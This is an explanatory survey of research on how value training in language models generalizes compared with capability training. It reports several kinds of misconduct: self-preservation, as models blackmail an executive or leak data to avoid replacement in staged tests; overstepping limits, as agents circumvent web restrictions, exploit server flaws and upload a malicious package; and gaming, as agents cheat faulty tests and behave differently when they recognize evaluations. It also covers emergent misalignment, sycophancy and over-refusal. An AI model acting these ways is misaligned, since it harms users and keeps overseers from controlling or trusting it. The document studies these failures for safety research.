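The derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the loss is smallest when q equals p. An assistant that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 points on average if it reports 70%, and 0.30 if it claims to be certain. Exaggerating confidence therefore raises the average loss, as long as someone knows the right answers.

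Fein and colleagues tested how well reward models would teach the same value. They attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. An ideal model would favour high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. The rank correlation between the top-scoring confidence level and the answer's correctness was at most 0.35, and about zero for the oldest model, so a simple scoring rule would teach the value much better.

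Other values have checkable parts too. A script can look up every title an assistant cites and withhold reward if one does not exist. A company can compare the refund an assistant calculated with the amount it told the customer. But each check covers only part of the value. A real source may not support the claim next to it, and an assistant can state the correct refund in a sentence that most customers will overlook. Checks on many skills are also incomplete, since a program can pass all its tests and still be hard for others to maintain.

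Verifiable rewards and reward models also need different repairs. Shapira and colleagues regard a bias in a verifiable reward as a failure of specification, because a correct check would have distinguished good answers from bad ones. But a reward model is supposed to reproduce people's preferences, so they treat its systematic biases as reflections of the feedback. A developer can fix a unit test by adding the missing case, while fixing a reward model may require different raters, different comparisons or a training method that ignores some of what the raters preferred.

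Nobody appears to have counted false proxies across all four kinds of signal, and a count would depend heavily on which tasks researchers included. The available evidence still suggests that false proxies depend more on whether a signal is checkable or judged than on whether it teaches a capability or a value. For example, a good check used to teach a narrow value can carry fewer false proxies than a reward model used to teach arithmetic.

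### What asymmetry remains

Developers can find good checks for many more skills than values. For example, a company can compute the correct refund for thousands of past orders, but it cannot compute whether the assistant treated each customer fairly. If training for values relies more on reward signals based on judgment, values will on average pick up more false proxies than capabilities do, even if nothing about values themselves causes the problem.

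Judged skills also tend to have an outside standard that can eventually expose the judges' mistakes. Raters may prefer a confident medical diagnosis, but later tests can show that it was wrong. Fein and colleagues could measure errors in reward models because their questions had known answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues had to use the human majority as their standard for features such as flattery, which cannot reveal a bias that most people share.

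Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) make this limit precise in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a method can use the differences between raters to separate what all of them properly care about from their individual biases. One assumption is that no spurious feature influences every rater. If one does, the method cannot distinguish it from what the raters properly care about. For example, if every rater finds a polite refusal fairer than a blunt one with the same content, politeness will look like part of fairness.

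Raters often work quickly, so a preference they all share may still be a mistake, even if fairness is, as some would argue, what people agree on after careful thought. A reader of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* imagines that a quick look at an answer has a correlation of 0.8 with how good it really is, and a careful look a correlation of 0.95. Careful ratings would then help a great deal, but the two kinds of rating would still share some errors, and training could not remove those. This problem affects anything without an outside standard, which includes most values and a smaller share of skills, such as writing good prose.

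The correlation between looking good and being good may also weaken as systems become more capable. According to the post, an AI in training can usually appear successful only by doing the right thing. With more freedom and ability, it may gain other options, such as interfering with the people or software that check its work. Those options score high on apparent success and low on honesty, and they were absent from earlier comparisons, so raters had no chance to reject them.

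Perhaps the deepest asymmetry between values and capabilities is that every reward signal shapes what a system favours, even signals that developers intend only for skills. Suppose a company trains a model to program, and some of the unit tests are easy to cheat. The model may keep getting better at programming, since cheating also takes skill, but it becomes less inclined to do what the user asked when passing the tests is easier. The developers would see a higher capability score, even though the training had damaged a value they weren't trying to train.

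Conversely, a reward model that favours confident answers may make an assistant less accurate, as the trivia results suggest. But a model that has learned to sound confident may still be able to give a careful answer when a user asks for one. In that case, the model still has the skill and only its habit of using it has changed, and that habit falls under values by the definitions used here.

A flaw in any part of a model's training can therefore damage its values, whereas capabilities are affected mainly by flaws in the signals that teach them. This difference matters more if habits learned in one kind of task carry over to others. If a model that cheats on unit tests stays honest with customers, the damage is limited to programming, and good value training elsewhere can still succeed.

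## How far value training transfers in language models

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money and called for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

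The insecure code alone does not explain the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misconduct largely disappeared when Betley's group presented the same code as material for a security course. The model apparently learned less from the code than from what the code implied about an assistant that would provide it unasked. So training that seems to teach a skill can also teach a value.

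### How bad habits spread

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers produced the same broad misconduct, while correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misconduct than absurd ones.

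The same researchers used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example, but the misconduct still spread. They infer that broad misconduct is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar result for a small set of directions in a model's activity that existed before the harmful training.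 Blocking those directions during training reduced broad misconduct from 27.7% to zero.

These characters seem to come from pretraining text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features to web documents about villains and domination. Further training on those documents did not reliably cause misconduct, but training on question-and-answer pairs derived from them did. This supports the argument that a little value training can pick out a concept a model already has. It also shows that training can pick out the wrong concept when the developer is thinking only about code.

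Ordinary training data is rarely wrong throughout, and the effect is weaker in realistic cases. When Wang and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad malice. A company whose unit tests are easy to cheat therefore has reason to worry about its model's honesty outside programming, though it should not expect the model to start recommending crimes.

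Domingues and colleagues measured how much the effect varies. They trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and tested eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. If a model shows some misconduct at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its score is

(r′ − r)/(1 − r)

The score is the increase in the misconduct rate after training, divided by the largest increase possible. For example, a rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

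Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost skill, because the model also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests. Qwen's score may be low because the training method changed only part of its unusual architecture. The study also used only one training run per combination and relied on language models to judge the answers. Deception was the most consistent change, rising in every model, though only trivially in Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.425 on deception despite an average of only 0.079.

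It is less clear how permanent the damage is. Wang and colleagues used about 200 examples of good behaviour to remove the misconduct caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to repair a model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length, which was a spurious feature here too. When the lengths were equalized, models could go through repeated cycles of misconduct and repair.

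Repairs to a model's behaviour can also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: mixing harmless data into the training, adding good examples afterwards, and telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is wanted. After each one, models could pass standard tests yet show the same broad misconduct when a prompt contained certain cues. Such cues can be hard to predict, according to the paper.

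### Rewarding good conduct in one field

If narrow training on bad conduct affects a model's behavior more broadly, narrow training on good conduct might too. OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write conversations in 12 fields that challenge those traits. In one, a user about to publish a blog post on turmeric asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real. The rubric rewards retracting the claim and penalizes inventing references.

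The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mix with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained for the same amount on the ordinary mix alone. They ran 53 evaluations of safety, honesty and usefulness that others had built independently, some public and some internal to OpenAI. The model trained with the new data did better on 44 of them, 30 by a statistically significant margin, and significantly worse on three. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

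In a stricter test, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations, and the evaluations covered other subjects. The health-trained model did better on 17 of the 19 evaluations, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. On programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. On questions from Betley's group, though, the gain of 3.7 points could have been due to chance. Transfer also worked in the opposite direction, as a model trained on the traits without any health or science conversations improved on health evaluations.

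These gains depended on what was rewarded. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the intended traits, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations, but it did not improve significantly on any of them when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness. Rewarding a value can therefore improve a model's behavior substantially in areas well outside the one the reward targets.

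Some of the gain might come from the trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in these evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But among questions that both models answered, it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. The extra refusals make the model less useful to users, but they cannot account for most of the improvement.

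The training also made good conduct harder to undo. The researchers trained models further on bad medical advice and then measured three kinds of conduct outside medicine. Average scores fell by 0.36 for a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning and by 0.10 for the model trained on the traits. They did not test a model with ordinary reinforcement learning this way, so any long period of reinforcement learning might offer similar protection.

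The evaluations may be closer to the training than they appear. A question about turmeric and a programming task look unrelated, but an assistant that avoids false claims may do well on both. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this as part of their hypothesis that many kinds of good conduct depend on a few broad tendencies. Such transfer is still valuable to a company that wants an honest assistant in several departments, but it is weaker evidence about situations that require a different value or in which honesty conflicts with something else.

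### Near-copies of the test, and advice about dilemmas

Developers could also train directly on the situations in which a model has misbehaved. Anthropic tried this after the Claude 4 misconduct described earlier, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports the results. In the staged tests, the model works for a fictional company, has a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an executive who plans to replace it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such scenarios.

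The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced misconduct only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction to weigh the ethics, for example by being open about uncertainty and respecting established rules. Training on these answers with the instruction removed reduced misconduct to 3%.

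The assistant did the right thing in every example in both sets, but the sets differed in how it explained its choice. Many of the original answers ignored the unethical option, so they fitted the goal "do the assigned task" as well as "do not blackmail people", the same ambiguity as with the coin at the end of the level. Explanations rule out some of the alternative goals that the examples would otherwise fit.

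Training on near-copies of the test can also improve test results without improving the model's behavior elsewhere. The researchers therefore wrote a very different set of examples, in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice. The assistant has no tools and is not itself tempted to misbehave. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice data reduced misconduct to about 1%, a result that took 85 million tokens of near-copies with ethical explanations. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment that resembled neither dataset.

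The quality of the advice also mattered. In the last step of preparation, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. So training on examples about this subject, with an assistant discussing ethics, was not enough. Rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, and the experiment does not show which improvement mattered.

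Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on near-copies of test scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, which were not trained on near-copies, though those models also differ from it in other ways.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about fictional AIs in pretraining. This fits Lazar's suggestion that value training brings out one character, which weakens in unfamiliar situations. To change what the model falls back on, Kutasov and colleagues trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training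 on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues mainly tested Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. The methods give the model good examples, but the rest of its training still has to reward behavior consistent with those examples.

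### The same examples, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples alone determine a value. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on identical conversations in which an assistant expresses tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These tastes could reflect a general preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or no wider preference.

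Before the cheese conversations, each copy was trained on documents about its own model spec, a written description of how a model should behave. One spec explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. The first copy came to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the conversations. So the conversations shaped the models' values in a direction set by the documents.

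The method also worked on a more serious problem. The researchers wrote a spec explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents about the spec, and then trained them on simple conversations. In the tests, each model acted as a company's email agent and learned that it might be replaced. It could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

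| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct before this training | 68% | 54% |
| After conversations that include the assistant's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| After documents and conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents may help less as the amount of other training grows. After training on up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B showed almost no misconduct, with or without training on the documents. The test could then no longer show a difference, so it is unclear whether the documents would help in larger training runs on harder tests.

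Li and colleagues also compared three specs built around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third split them into more detailed rules. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harming someone. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with reasons. The detailed rules helped by covering more situations, and the reasons helped by explaining the purpose of the rules.

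### When documents make no difference

Training on documents does not always have such effects. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents (340 million tokens) about AIs that chose to behave well, another on the same number about AIs that chose to behave badly, and a control on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

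On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the model trained on text about good AIs did best and the one trained on text about bad AIs did worst. The gap shrank on questions taken from a textbook and mostly vanished in conversation, where only two of seven tests separated the two models. The model trained on text about good AIs did better on a blackmail test, but the other did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks with tools, all three models had about the same average score.

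In conversation, models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the control. The effect was again broad, but this time its direction depended little on whether the AIs in the documents behaved well. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI safety may matter more.

Training on documents worked for Li's group but not for OpenAI, possibly in part because of the training that followed. Li's documents had little effect on the email agents unless the models were then trained on conversations in which the assistant acted on the spec, and OpenAI's models had no such training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's stories reduced blackmail when only generic chat examples followed. The kind of document may matter too. OpenAI used accounts of AIs choosing between a good and a bad action, while Anthropic's documents described one character and its reasons at length.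 OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, although Li's group used only 41 million on its larger models.

Even when a model learns a belief from documents, that belief may not affect how its conduct generalizes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to stop a model that learns to cheat for reward from developing other misconduct. The experimenters first trained the model on documents implying that such cheating is compatible with good behaviour, and the model held to this view under direct questioning and in debate. Misconduct still spread once the model learned to cheat. It spread far less when a prompt presented cheating as acceptable while the model was learning to cheat. A model's stated views are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from its training examples.

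### Which values move together

These experiments used a few values that the researchers chose in advance. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured transfer more systematically in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained models on 49 of them, one value at a time, and measured the effect on all 66. They did this for four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using two training methods for each.

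The measurements come from 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener who has read conflicting advice about pruning roses demands a definite answer, so a direct reply and a cautious one conflict. If training on one value changes how far a model follows another value from a to a′, the transfer score is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if it rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls

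For example, a rise from 0.50 to 0.59 gives a score of +0.18, and a fall from 0.50 to 0.41 gives −0.18. For Qwen-3-8B trained with direct preference optimization, the average score was 0.33 on the value that training targeted, while other values shifted by an average of 0.18 in either direction. Side effects were on average more than half as large as the intended effect, and some were harmful. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another.

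The researchers then tried to predict these effects before training. The similarity between written descriptions of two values barely predicted the transfer between them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The model's internal activity was a better predictor. For each value, the researchers collected answers that supported it and answers that opposed it, recorded the model's internal activity for both, and took the average difference. Values with similar differences tended to move together, and the best methods based on internal activity reached a correlation of 0.45. No similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while transfer from one value to another can differ from transfer in the reverse direction.

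A correlation of 0.45 is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The 0.05 correlation matters more in practice, because developers mostly choose values by reading and discussing descriptions, and two values can sound alike yet have little effect on each other in training. The pattern of side effects was similar across models and training methods, however, with an average correlation of 0.76, so a developer could measure side effects on a small model before training a large one.

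Emergent misalignment is partly predictable in a similar way. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured a model's internal activity on each test question before the harmful training, and used it to predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards.

Training a model to have good values can also have bad side effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples selected for particular values. Positive values made the models safer, but every value tested also made them more validating and sycophantic. Training for one value sometimes strengthened others that conflict with it. A customer-service assistant trained to be empathetic, for example, may become kinder to customers but also more likely to agree with a mistaken complaint.

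Value training often affects behavior far beyond its examples, which supports the view that developers do not have to cover every situation. But the effect is not always the intended one. Training on insecure code produced malice, training on the same cheese preferences produced either thrift or patriotism, and training on documents about badly behaved AIs sometimes improved behavior. In the experiments that controlled the effect best, developers explicitly rewarded the intended trait or gave the model reasons that ruled out other explanations of the examples.

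Two models can look equally affected by their training on a single overall score even when one has become much more deceptive than the other. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of models with identical rates of misconduct on the eight questions that most studies use. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct, most often deception.

### Could the models be recognizing the tests?

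Good test results would be weaker evidence of transfer if models recognize tests and behave better in them. Comparing a trained model with a baseline removes part of this problem, because the baseline can recognize tests too. But training might make a model better at noticing tests, or teach it to behave well only when it notices one, and either effect would look like successful transfer.

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of a test. Anthropic later withheld Haiku 4.5's full results on the blackmail scenario and two similar ones because the model often remarked that it was being tested. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company said the model probably recognized the tests even when it did not mention them. Training on near-copies may not have caused this recognition, but the case shows how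 a score can improve while becoming less informative.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic analysis of a model that showed almost no misconduct in tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognizing a test, its misconduct increased. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. The two findings are compatible, because a remark in a model's reasoning is only a rough sign of what it has recognized, and a model can recognize a test without acting on it.

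Later training may strengthen the link between a model's internal representation of being in a test and its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined successive stages of OLMo's training and found that the model already had some such representation after pretraining. Manipulating it changed the model's behaviour more after each later stage. This is a reason to take the objection seriously even for models that had no near-copies in their training.

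In OpenAI's trait study, 16 of the 53 evaluations used data from real conversations, which are harder to recognize as tests. The trained model improved on 14 of these, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Some of that difference could come from the model recognizing tests, but the evaluations also measured different things, and some may have left less room for improvement. The gains on real conversations make it unlikely that artificial prompts explain the whole effect, but its true size remains uncertain.

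More realistic tests also help somewhat. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute imitated the software that programmers use to work with Claude. Models could barely distinguish the imitation from records of real use on ordinary tasks. The researchers then gave four models chances to sabotage safety research and found no sabotage. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5.

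When Souly's group asked models directly, however, the models still said the sabotage scenarios seemed more like tests than real work did. Better software cannot fix this, because an invitation to sabotage safety research is suspicious in itself. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment, but that it also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. A direct check would be to suppress the internal activity linked to recognizing tests in both a value-trained model and its baseline, then measure the gap in their behaviour again. If the gap remained, the training would have changed more than how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

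## Tests of capability and value under the same shift

The experiments on value training show how far a value can spread, but not whether a skill taught in the same way would have spread further. To find out, researchers would have to measure both a skill and a value before and after the same distribution shift. Several studies come close, but none compares the two on fully equal terms.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

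To compare how well a skill and a value generalize, researchers have to test both under the same shift. Suppose they test an assistant's arithmetic on slightly harder refund calculations, and its honesty with customers who offer it money to lie. If honesty drops more, that may only be because the honesty test changed more. Ideally, researchers measure both from the same transcripts.

A fair test would also train capabilities and values on the same number of examples, with the same share of wrong labels and, unlike in CoinRun, the same number of situations that distinguish a proxy from the intended behaviour.

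Pretraining can teach a model part of a capability or a value before later training begins. A model that has read millions of worked sums needs little further training in subtraction, and one that has read many stories about bribery may start out expecting an agent to take the money. Li and colleagues showed, in an experiment involving cheese, that documents a model reads shortly before value training can also change which value it learns.

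Finally, the scores need a common scale. A success rate of 70% is poor if guessing gives 50% and excellent if the model could never exceed 75%. One solution is to measure how much of the possible gain carried over:

(S − Z)/(T − Z)

Z is the success rate in the new situations before any training, S is the rate there after training in the old situations, and T is the rate there after training directly on the new ones. The share of the possible gain that carries over is (S − Z)/(T − Z). In an invented example, a skill with Z = 10%, S = 70% and T = 90% keeps 60/80, or 75%, of the possible gain. A value with Z = 50%, S = 75% and T = 90% keeps 25/40, or 62.5%. The value has the higher success rate after the shift, but less of its training carried over. This measures only how well training transfers. "Harder to generalize" can also mean that failures are harder to notice or do more harm, and those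 need separate measurements.

### Reward models on 69 shifts

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, across 69 shifts. The largest model was LLaMA-30B, which is now several generations old. In each test, the model had to pick which of two answers followed an instruction better. To account for any ability the model lacked, the researchers divided its accuracy by the accuracy it reached after tuning on up to 650 examples of the new kind of instruction. They call this ratio elicitation.

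Elicitation was high on many shifts that were simply large: 87% from programming to American history, 96% from ordinary Python to a version with altered syntax, and 75% from easy visual puzzles to very hard ones. A second kind of shift tested for a specific wrong generalization. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher. Larger models generalized better across the large shifts but, on average, no better across the second kind.

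Skills seem to have transferred well and one value, following instructions, poorly, but the two groups of shifts also differ in other ways. Clymer and colleagues designed the probing shifts to expose errors, and some of those shifts tested skills, such as solving logic problems that people tend to get wrong.

Most of the performance gap between the large and probing shifts existed before training. The researchers calculated a second score, (S − Z)/T, which subtracts the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the untrained model assigns the higher probability as text. On this score, standard fine-tuning averaged 0.07 on the large shifts and 0.09 on the probing ones, while random guessing would have averaged −0.24 and 0.08. The untrained model was therefore well above chance on the large shifts and somewhat below it on the probing ones. Training improved both by a similar, small amount, which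 left the model near chance on the probing shifts.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Also in 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model can learn from the flawed labels of a weaker one. They scored the student by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

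GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on common language tasks when its teacher was at about the level of GPT-2. An extra training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Results were worst for reward modelling with ChatGPT data, where the student usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

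Reward modelling is the task most closely related to values, but its low score is weak evidence that values generalize worse. The language tasks included questions about ethics, and chess, a pure skill, also transferred badly from weak teachers. Predicting preferences is itself a skill, since a reward model judges answers without acting on its judgement. The experiment also varied the teacher's quality, not the situation. Burns and colleagues add that human text in pretraining may have made good performance artificially easy to bring out.

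Later work has focused on label quality. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical study from 2025, traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns that a student can overfit to weak labels if it trains too long. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li report that some weak labels harm the student and propose using weak labels selectively. Poor labels could interfere with learning a skill as easily as with learning a value.

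### The same questions under two labels

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) removed any difference in difficulty by asking the same questions on both sides of the shift. Each multiple-choice question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They first trained a small Gemma model to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. Once the model was playing each character about half the time, the researchers rewarded correct answers under label A only.

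Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Under label B it fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer these questions, because it answered the same ones under label A.

A simplified mathematical model explains the collapse. Character i has a score η_i that determines its share w_i of the responses, and it earns an average reward r_i in training. If r̄ is the average over all responses, training changes the score at the rate

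w_i(r_i − r̄)

Suppose Alice receives a reward of 0.6 under label A, Bob receives 0, and each gives half the responses. The average reward r̄ is then 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. These rates don't depend on performance under label B, so training can eliminate the only character that answers under label B while the reward keeps improving.

More training does not always fix the problem. In another version, the labels were years, and the model learned to imitate characters that answer questions up to a certain year and refuse later ones. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

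These experiments show that a change in what a model's behaviour favours can look like a loss of ability. They do not estimate how often this happens, because the researchers built the characters into the model. The experiments also included no skill with its own training signal for comparison.

### A skill and a habit from one training run

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) measured how a skill and a value changed in the same training run. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed one and asked for confirmation. Every proposed answer was correct, so "agree with the user" fitted the data as well as "agree if the user is right".

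The model got better at these problems and also at calculating remainders, which were not in the examples. It also became more likely to confirm users' wrong answers, especially in mathematics but also about capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted a false confirmation only if the model answered correctly when asked plainly, so ignorance cannot explain the change.

With the same model and data, the skill therefore improved beyond the training problems while honesty got worse. But the data demonstrated the skill much more clearly, since every example showed correct arithmetic and none distinguished honesty from flattery. A matched experiment would make the arithmetic ambiguous too, perhaps by using only pairs like 4 and 12, where the greatest common divisor is the smaller number. A model trained on those might answer 8 instead of 4 for the pair 8 and 12, and its skill would then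 appear to generalize as poorly as its honesty.

Azarbal and colleagues also tried to prevent the sycophancy by adding examples in which the assistant rejects false claims about capital cities. These did not prevent sycophancy on common-divisor problems, and only examples about common divisors did. Honesty thus failed to carry over from geography to arithmetic, although that is a bigger step than from divisors to remainders.

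In a comparison of seven methods, protecting the model's values generally left it somewhat less skilled. A simple penalty for departing from the original model's answers on the protective examples did better than more elaborate methods. The sycophancy results varied widely between runs, so small differences between methods mean little. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a better trade-off from temporarily strengthening the unwanted trait during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it.

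### Incidents in which ability held and restraint lapsed

Real incidents seem to show the same pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases from October and earlier in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, used link shorteners to get around limits on its web tool, and reached data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the cases included an invented tip to the police. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

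An assessment that Anthropic published in September is more informative about ability. During a cybersecurity exercise, a configuration error connected Claude Mythos 5 to the real internet. The model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic later showed the outputs from this run to other copies of the model, one at a time and without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but its reasoning during the task was biased towards continuing.

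Such cases cannot give a failure rate. Anthropic found seven runs of this kind by searching about 481 million transcripts, but in most of those transcripts the model had no comparable opportunity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of them. The collection is also biased towards competent agents, because an agent that tries to get past a restriction but lacks the skill is less likely to cause an incident. Incidents will therefore mostly show intact ability even if ability often fails.

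Counting every run of a test solves only part of this problem, because the rate depends heavily on the exercise and the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, with open internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. When Anthropic recreated its own incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that building evaluations that represent behaviour in ordinary use is an open research problem.

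### Controlled tests of restraint

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested the restraint of 20,111 agents across multiple experiments. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

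The models' weights were the same throughout, so the change came from the situation. Part of the change may reflect ability, because agents can also learn how to cheat from a teammate's code. When single agents saw a working cheat without attribution, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. But approval mattered too, since adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

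The 94% rate was measured after agents had seen a cheat accepted, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is unclear how often agents see this in ordinary use. The experiment also has no comparable score for honest programming, because correct code always failed the faulty test. Not every capable model showed the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

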